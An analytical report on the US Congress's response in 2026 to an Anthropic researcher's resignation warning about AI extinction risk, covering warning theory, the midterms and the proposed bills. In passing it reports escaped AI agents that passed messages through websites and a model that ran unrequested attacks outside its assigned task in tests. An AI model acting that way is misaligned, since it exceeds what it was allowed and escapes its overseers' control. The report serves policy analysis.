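The table counts the responses that these letters and news reports describe. It separates bills with published text from ideas that members only announced or discussed. Hawley's letter to OpenAI appears both as a letter and as an investigation.

| Response in Congress | 21 July–7 September | 8–11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Bills with a text | 2 | 0 |
| Proposals without a text | 1 | 6 |
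| Letters and public demands to companies or the Speaker | 6 | 3 |
| Formal investigations | 0 | 1 |
| Hearings on the incidents | None reported | None reported |
| Members involved | At least 33 | "Dozens" |

Congress produced more letters in the seven weeks before the resignation than in the four days after it, and the only two bills with text also came from those seven weeks. But Congress was far more active per day in the four days after, and much more of that activity concerned extinction and superintelligence. The resignation therefore sped up a reaction that had already begun and changed its subject. The count is rough because reporters were looking for reactions in September and may have missed quieter ones in August.

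Timing also affects the comparison. The investigators published their report in August, when Congress is usually away from Washington, so few members were around to discuss it. Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, when American politics traditionally resumes. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because House members reacted to him even though the House didn't return until the following week.

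The one formal investigation is also hard to credit to Coxon. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a six-page letter on 9 September. It cited "new, disturbing evidence" about the Hugging Face incident and asked 16 detailed questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The letter drew heavily on the August assessment and discussed its limits. Hawley's staff probably started writing it before Coxon posted, though they could have finished it in a day. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that Hawley used the recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen his case. Dated drafts of the letter would show whether those warnings were added late.

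### Had the evidence been waiting for a trigger?

One explanation is that worry had built up over the summer and Coxon's resignation triggered a response. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile from the Wall Street Journal, says he "lit a match" to a pile of worrying developments. Several lawmakers also spoke of the resignation alongside other concerns. Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" in the case for his kill switch bill, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan mentioned resigning researchers and escaping models in the same sentence. Coxon wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American AI companies to agree on a pace, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

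An earlier resignation provides a rough test. A safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Congress didn't respond with a week of proposals. He spoke before the break-in, which fits the idea that Coxon's resignation moved Congress only because the summer's incidents had come first. But the earlier researcher's warning was also vaguer than Coxon's, which may explain the difference too.

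Cruz's reaction fits too. When asked on television about the post, he recalled that Musk had told him the previous year that AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity. So Cruz already knew that a prominent AI developer held this belief. By September, he probably took it more seriously or felt safer discussing it.

However, Congress may also have been reacting to other news. The week before the resignation, OpenAI had told reporters that its latest model was artificial general intelligence. In the week of the resignation, six research groups said the escaped agents had used at least ten more websites to pass messages. If Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, some lawmakers might have reacted to those stories instead.

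### Did the cost make him credible?

A costly signal is a statement made credible by what the speaker gives up to make it. It works when people who don't mean what they say would rarely pay the price. For a lawmaker judging whether a warning is sincere, the calculation is:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of sincere people who would pay ÷ share of insincere people who would pay)

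Suppose she starts at even odds that the researcher is sincere, and that 20% of sincere researchers and 10% of publicity seekers would post an alarming message if they gave up nothing by doing so. Such a post raises the odds to two to one, or 67%. Now suppose that 2% of sincere researchers would also give up their job and shares, but only 0.1% of publicity seekers would. If the researcher does this, the odds become 20 to one, or about 95%. She can then be fairly confident that he believes what he says, although he could still be wrong.

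Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Researchers who had earlier left Google over safety had presumably worked there long enough to keep their stock.

But the lost shares can't explain the first reactions, because Mills didn't break that story until the evening of 9 September, Washington time. Cruz had discussed the post on daytime television before then, and many of the week's proposals date from the same day. Lawmakers did know about the resignation, so they may have been responding to the loss of a job.

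The sacrifice was also smaller than it first appeared, so anyone who found Coxon credible because he had given up everything was mistaken. He kept his shares in OpenAI, the other company he accused of gambling with people's lives. At a Stanford event that autumn, a professor asked why he hadn't given them up. "I like money, bro," he answered, and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might return to an AI company. None of this suggests he was lying in September. If anything, a shareholder who calls for limits on OpenAI may be arguing against his own financial interest.

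### A short message that colleagues confirmed

Coxon's main claim fits in one sentence and takes no technical knowledge to understand. His post had nearly 76 million views within hours and over 115 million by the following evening. A view on X may mean only that the post appeared on a screen, but even a small fraction of 115 million is a large audience. The investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang were among those who responded, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026). When a post is that widely seen, each member of Congress can assume that colleagues and voters have seen it too.

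Brevity alone can't explain the reaction, because the investigators also summarised their findings in a short thread on X, which Greenblatt (2026) reprinted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The difference may be that Coxon spoke as an insider about his own colleagues, while readers of the investigators' thread had to understand what the agents were doing before they could be frightened by it.

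It probably helped that current employees agreed with Coxon, because their agreement made Coxon hard to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that concern about extinction tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Journal that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That may be true of most politicians, but AI companies had been briefing congressional committees since at least April.

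The number of employees who spoke out doesn't seem to matter much. More than 1,100 had signed the letter about managing the pace of AI, and it drew far less attention than Coxon and a few colleagues did. But the signatories made a cautious request about international tools, while Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. Hubinger also replied so soon after the resignation that nobody can separate his effect from Coxon's based on timing. A better test would be a similar resignation where colleagues publicly disagreed with the person leaving.

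### Did the election matter?

The midterm elections were eight weeks away when Coxon posted. Polls that autumn found wide support for regulating AI, so members had a reason to be seen responding. Many Democrats promised to deal with AI in 2027 if they won control of Congress, and Representative Joe Morelle said Republicans should be ashamed of doing nothing. The House had only four working days left before the election, so members could announce a plan without having to vote on it.

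But the election was already only ten weeks away when the investigators published their report. It can help explain why lawmakers reacted strongly in September, but not why they reacted so much less two weeks earlier. Many of the most prominent senators also weren't up for reelection. Cruz, Hawley, Sanders and Ruben Gallego, who proposed a Senate select committee on AI, had all won six-year terms in 2024, though they might still have wanted to help their parties or their own future campaigns. If the election was the main cause, House members in close races should have spoken up more often than those in safe seats, and interest should fall sharply after November. Researchers could check both using members' public statements.

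### The sceptics

The warning did not persuade everyone in Congress. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that making extreme predictions usually damages a person's credibility. It is sensible to doubt strangers who make such predictions, since most of them fail. The Democrat's reaction also suggests that counts of public statements exaggerate the warning's effect, because members who thought less of Coxon after reading it had little reason to say so publicly.

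However, humanity's survival in 2030 would not prove Coxon's main claim wrong, because he said only that insiders believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He took a little more risk when he told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he said "could" there too.

The same Democrat supported a select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me". Some members may support new institutions because they want someone else to learn about AI, so their support doesn't show that they are alarmed.

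Other sceptics questioned where the warning came from. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Some of those groups have ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, whose advocacy group supports Trump's AI agenda, called the push for government regulation "naked political activism". Cruz had also called the thread "highly concerning", which is consistent with wondering who was promoting it.

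Coxon replied that the decision to leave was his own. He later said he had made it alone and then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety, some of whom quickly spread his message. His account contradicts the idea that someone else planned his resignation, but not that he had help publicizing it. Messages from the days before 8 September would show how much help he had, but not whether AI is dangerous, because people can coordinate to spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

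His opponents and the AI companies were also trying to shape what Congress did next. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and added, "We intend to use it."

### What one episode can establish

Coxon's post followed a summer of incidents, involved personal sacrifice, was easy to repeat, won support from current employees and appeared just before an election. Because all five were true at once, nobody can tell from this episode how much each one mattered. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing three senators together on one piece of legislation after years of hearings and forums had failed. That claim is too confident, since Cruz and Sanders had each already been working on AI legislation.

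A single case can still rule out some simple explanations. The kill switch bill came seven weeks before the resignation, so Congress had not been ignoring the incidents until then. Lawmakers also did not need to know about the lost shares before responding.

An experiment could distinguish between three of the explanations. It could follow Schiff and Schiff's study of state legislators, which randomly varied the emails that offices received. Researchers could send offices eight versions of a real warning from a former AI employee, each with or without a summary of the July incidents, a sentence about the shares he gave up, and a statement of support from a serving colleague. If adding the incident summary increased responses most, whatever else the email contained, accumulated evidence would look like the best explanation. If adding the sentence about the shares did, cost would look like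 the best explanation. Repeating the experiment after an election would help test the fourth explanation, and adding a version that made the same points in a long report would test the fifth.

A newer finding allows an easier check. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs. At least two members of Congress, Casar and Hawley, had cited the August investigation within two weeks of its publication. If many more cited the British tests as quickly, that would suggest September's alarm had made Congress more attentive to technical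 evidence. If hardly any did, members had probably been responding mostly to Coxon.

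## Why do leaders who have been warned often not act?

By mid-September 2026, almost everyone in Washington must have heard that AI might be dangerous. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of members of Congress had called for action after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and that the two chambers had dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. In early December there was still no federal law on the safety of frontier AI. IST's survey of security professionals also found that action lagged behind judgement about the risk.

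A warning can fail at four points. The leader may not receive it, may not believe it, may believe it but give other problems priority, or may want to respond and still not act. These failures have different remedies. Better briefings, for example, do little for a minister who already accepts the warning but can't get a bill through parliament.

### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel while most of its army was at home. Over 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Israel had received several good warnings, and they failed at different points.

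One warning never reached Israel's leaders. On 1 October 1973, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the army's southern command, wrote that a large Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior didn't pass the report on.

Leaders heard another warning and didn't believe it. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian troops had moved into attack positions. Israeli military intelligence officers thought Egypt would not fight until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They interpreted the troop movements to fit that theory.

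Meir had other problems to deal with. In late September, gunmen took Jewish emigrants hostage on a train in Austria, and the Austrian government agreed to close a transit camp in return for their release. Meir flew to Vienna to object. When her cabinet met on 3 October, ministers discussed Austria rather than the armies on Israel's borders.

Early on 6 October, Israel's best Egyptian source said that war would begin that day. This time Meir believed the warning, but her advisers disagreed about the response. The chief of staff wanted to call up the whole army and strike first from the air, while the defence minister wanted a smaller call-up. Meir approved a large call-up but refused to strike first, partly because she feared losing American support. The attack began a few hours later, before most reservists could reach the front.

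A false alarm had made all this more likely. That spring, Israel's army had made expensive preparations for an Egyptian attack that did not come. The head of military intelligence had said war was unlikely, and being right made him more persuasive that autumn.

Warnings about AI are harder to act on than the ones Israel's leaders received. Those leaders had fought both enemies before and knew what an attack would look like. They had a standard response, the last warning gave the day of the attack, and by that afternoon everyone knew it was right. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, experts dispute the remedies, and few warnings come with a date. If ten years pass without a disaster, people will still argue about whether the warnings were wrong, were early, or frightened companies into taking more care. But leaders probably have more than a few hours to respond to AI, so they can start with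 modest measures such as testing.

### Why leaders doubt good warnings

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes are seldom made by the people who collect intelligence, and more often by the leaders who receive it. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, so leaders can fit it to what they already expect. Extra reports may not help, because they give leaders more material to choose from.

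Betts doubted that reorganising the agencies would solve this. If analysts always present the worst case, leaders will learn to ignore their warnings after repeated false alarms. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the majority, colleagues may stop listening because they know he is only doing his job. Betts concluded that warnings will sometimes fail however well governments organise, and that governments should prepare to survive those failures. For AI, this is a good argument for emergency plans and a reliable way to shut models down, but preparing to recover is less useful against a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

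Leaders and analysts also pay attention to different things. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how they judged the intentions of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Intelligence analysts relied mostly on things they could count, such as weapons. Leaders gave more weight to vivid information, above all their own impressions of the other side's leaders. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler and trusted him too much. Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev and came to trust him sooner than many American analysts did, with much better results.

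If Yarhi-Milo's finding extends to AI, a senator may react more to a researcher who quits his job than to a table of test results. A politician can learn something about a foreign leader's character by meeting him, but a senator who meets the head of an AI company learns very little about whether the company can control its models, even if the executive is completely sincere.

In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto put less of the blame on leaders. They studied warnings before the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and found that whether a warning persuades depends on the conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person giving it and the person receiving it. A minister may accept a warning from a diplomat she has known for years but dismiss the same warning from a campaign group. The person giving the warning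 therefore has to know what the minister cares about and what she has the power to do. The importance of the relationship fits Zelizer's finding that a nonpartisan staffer influenced state legislators more than advocates or lobbyists did. It also helps explain why some Republicans asked who was behind Coxon before they discussed what he had said.

These scholars mostly studied wars that happened, and in hindsight the accurate warnings stand out. A leader at the time sees them mixed in with warnings about wars that never come.

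### The cost of false alarms

Even a very good adviser will mostly give false warnings if the event is rare enough. Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens in one year out of 100. An adviser gives warning of 90% of these disasters, and she raises a false alarm in only 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, her record would look like this:

| | Adviser warns | Adviser doesn't warn | Total |
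|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| No disaster | 99 years | 891 years | 990 years |
| Total | 108 years | 892 years | 1,000 years |

Of her 108 warnings, 99 are false, so a disaster she warns of has only about an 8% chance of happening, even though her judgement is right in 90% of all years. There is about a 65% chance that her first five warnings will all be false. A politician could easily work with her for a whole career and never see her proved right.

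The politician would therefore be reasonable to doubt each warning, but that doesn't mean she should ignore it. The warning has raised the chance of disaster from 1% to 8%, and whether she should act depends on the costs. Suppose she can prevent the disaster by spending $1 billion. If the disaster would do $5 billion of damage, the precaution would save about $400 million on average, so it costs too much. If it would do $100 billion of damage, the precaution would save about $8 billion on average, and she should pay for it even though the money will probably be wasted. Over the 1,000 years, she and her successors would spend $108 billion on precautions and prevent $900 billion of damage, but they would also have to justify to voters 99 precautions that seemed pointless.

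A second adviser can help a great deal, but only if she is independent. If she is as accurate as the first adviser and their mistakes are unrelated, her warning raises the estimated chance of disaster from 8% to 45%. Her agreement adds nothing if she has only read the first adviser's report. The Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon worked at the same company and had seen much of the same evidence, so a senator shouldn't have counted their support as several independent warnings.

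Nobody knows what the numbers in this example would be for AI catastrophe. Some politicians may treat warnings about extinction as false alarms because earlier technological panics came to nothing. That record is a sensible starting point, but they can't use it to determine whether the chance of catastrophe is 8% or 0.1%. The potential loss is large enough that even the lower figure might justify some precautions.

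### Why a believed warning may still get low priority

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. At first experts know about the problem but few others care. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem. Enthusiasm cools once they learn how much a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things alone. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and attention shifts to a newer problem. After that, the original problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the alarm, because the agencies and programmes created at the peak still operate.

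Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most problems because pollution was visible and threatened nearly everyone, and the public could blame a small number of companies. Loss of control over AI would also threaten everyone, and only a few companies build frontier models, but the danger isn't visible between incidents. His essay describes a pattern drawn from American experience more than a tested theory. He didn't say how long each stage should last, so almost any rise and fall in attention will fit the pattern.

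The electoral reward for preventing a disaster is also weak. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saves about $15 of later damage, but they found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on relief and not for spending on preparation. Voters can see a relief cheque, but they won't see an AI catastrophe that a law prevented, and the law's sponsor may have to defend the cost of solving a problem that never appeared.

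#### What the midterms rewarded

The elections of 3 November 2026 seem at first to contradict this. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (The Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). Democrats won both chambers, and super PACs that favour the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

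But the NBC question combined AI with data centers, the buildings full of computers that run it, and voters mostly had local reasons to dislike those. Critics say data centers raise power bills and create too few jobs to justify their tax breaks. By one count, ten states had 41 local ballot measures to restrict them, and voters sided against the industry on all but one. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

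Voters also put other issues first. In the exit polls published by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called the cost of living and corruption major factors. In the *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published by PBS News, about four in ten chose the economy as the single most important issue, and three in ten chose the state of democracy. Strong opinions about data centers didn't always change votes. Most Republicans opposed having one built nearby but still voted for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

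Politicians therefore learned from the midterms that they can oppose the AI industry and win, at least when voters feel the cost themselves. They learned much less about whether preventing a loss of control wins votes. Congress's next move fits this reading. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for households against the cost of supplying data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced the bill in September, when alarm about extinction was at its height.

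### Reasons for holding back

American leaders gave several reasons for not legislating in September. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* collects most of them. President Trump described AI as a contest the United States had to win, and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that if Congress rushed into an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted lawmakers to avoid panic, treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, and meet the heads of the AI companies.

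Trump's reason is partly disbelief, since he had also called the danger a hoax. Johnson's is that a bad law would make things worse, and someone who fully accepts that AI might escape human control could still agree with him.

The strength of the argument about China depends on how much a rule would slow American companies. It is a serious objection to Bernie Sanders's proposed pause, which would stop the most advanced work in the United States and might not stop it in China. It is much weaker against the kill switch bill, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down. Ted Lieu replied that if humans couldn't turn off a rogue system, they might as well go to an island "and wait for the apocalypse". People who make the argument also assume that the country that wins the race will be able to control what it has built, which is what those who gave the warnings questioned.

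Johnson's case against acting in haste was stronger. The House was about to leave for the election campaign, and members disagreed about what they wanted. A law written that week could easily have set the wrong standard or covered the wrong models. But the shortage of time was partly a choice. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until AI safeguards passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a fellow Republican, wanted a special session. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for every senator, which would not have set the US back in the race with China.

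The Speaker's preference for a "partnership" with AI companies had its own risk. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee was negotiating a bipartisan bill that OpenAI strongly supported. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the bill would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

Congress's structure makes delay more likely whatever its members believe, because AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and a different committee handles each. Members who want a law can also fail to pass one because they disagree about what it should do. Some Democrats wanted to ban superintelligence, while others wanted only safety reviews or mandatory reporting.

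Holding hearings is safer than choosing between those laws. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes an AI program built by an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. In September, the program produced a memo advising Jeffries to pursue hearings on AI "rather than a bill". His office says he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so the memo isn't evidence of his motives. He had said publicly that lawmakers needed to act urgently.

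### What followed

The White House acted before Congress did. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Days later, Trump announced a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). By 16 October, the task force had started work with a 120-day deadline and had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

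President Trump rejected the warning but still did something about it, while many members of Congress who accepted it had not passed anything. Believing a warning is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on it. Trump may have wanted to reassure voters or to head off stricter rules.

The task force met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of the board review their compliance. Deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and the accord has no legal penalty for missing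 a deadline.

OpenAI had already signed agreements with four outside research groups on 16 November and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that its models work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of groups but argues that the deals fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

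#### Bills in Congress

Between September and December, proposals in Congress became much more specific. On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence along with their ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). By early December there were three detailed bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

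| Bill | Who would test models | What sets it apart | Sponsors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | One Democrat |
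| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | One Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the bills and the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold in those 18 months.

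None of these bills was close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers hadn't agreed on which ideas to include or whether federal rules should override state ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' new majorities will be 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

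Some Republican support is plausible. Nathaniel Moran, who proposed the kill switch bill with Lieu, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. He also co-chairs a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety and innovation, which more than two dozen House members have joined. It plans to help write bills and quickly inform Congress when an AI system malfunctions, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

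A select committee could bring the scattered work together, but neither chamber had created one by early December. In October, Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one.

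### Did attention last?

Attention to AI lasted well beyond the week of Coxon's resignation. Three months later, Congress had stronger bills than in September, the White House was setting deadlines, and Democrats were promising investigations. If politicians had only wanted to look busy before the election, we would expect interest to have dropped sharply after 3 November, but it didn't.

Leaders may also fail to act because another story takes their attention. A scandal involving a famous technology executive, an affair and a foreign rival, for example, would be far easier to follow than an argument about whether developers can control their models. If such a scandal broke soon after a warning about AI, it could occupy Congress for weeks with hearings and proposals to limit chip exports.

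*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that lawmakers have promised. Entries from the last week of November concern Nvidia, Google's dealings with schools, and the government's use of surveillance technology. Lawmakers and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, but that is now one topic among many.

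Nvidia's troubles may still have helped the bills on frontier AI. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Huang, used his conduct to argue that technology executives can't police themselves. Members who learn to distrust one company's assurances about chips may scrutinize another's assurances about safety more closely. But they may equally decide that the main danger is China getting American technology, which would strengthen the case for racing ahead.

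By early December, loss of control was still on the government agenda, but mainly because of the task force and the small group of members writing bills. Most political attention had gone to data centers and Nvidia. This looks like the start of the decline that Downs described, in which new institutions keep working on an issue as wider interest fades. Three months is too short to be sure, and another serious incident could reverse the decline.
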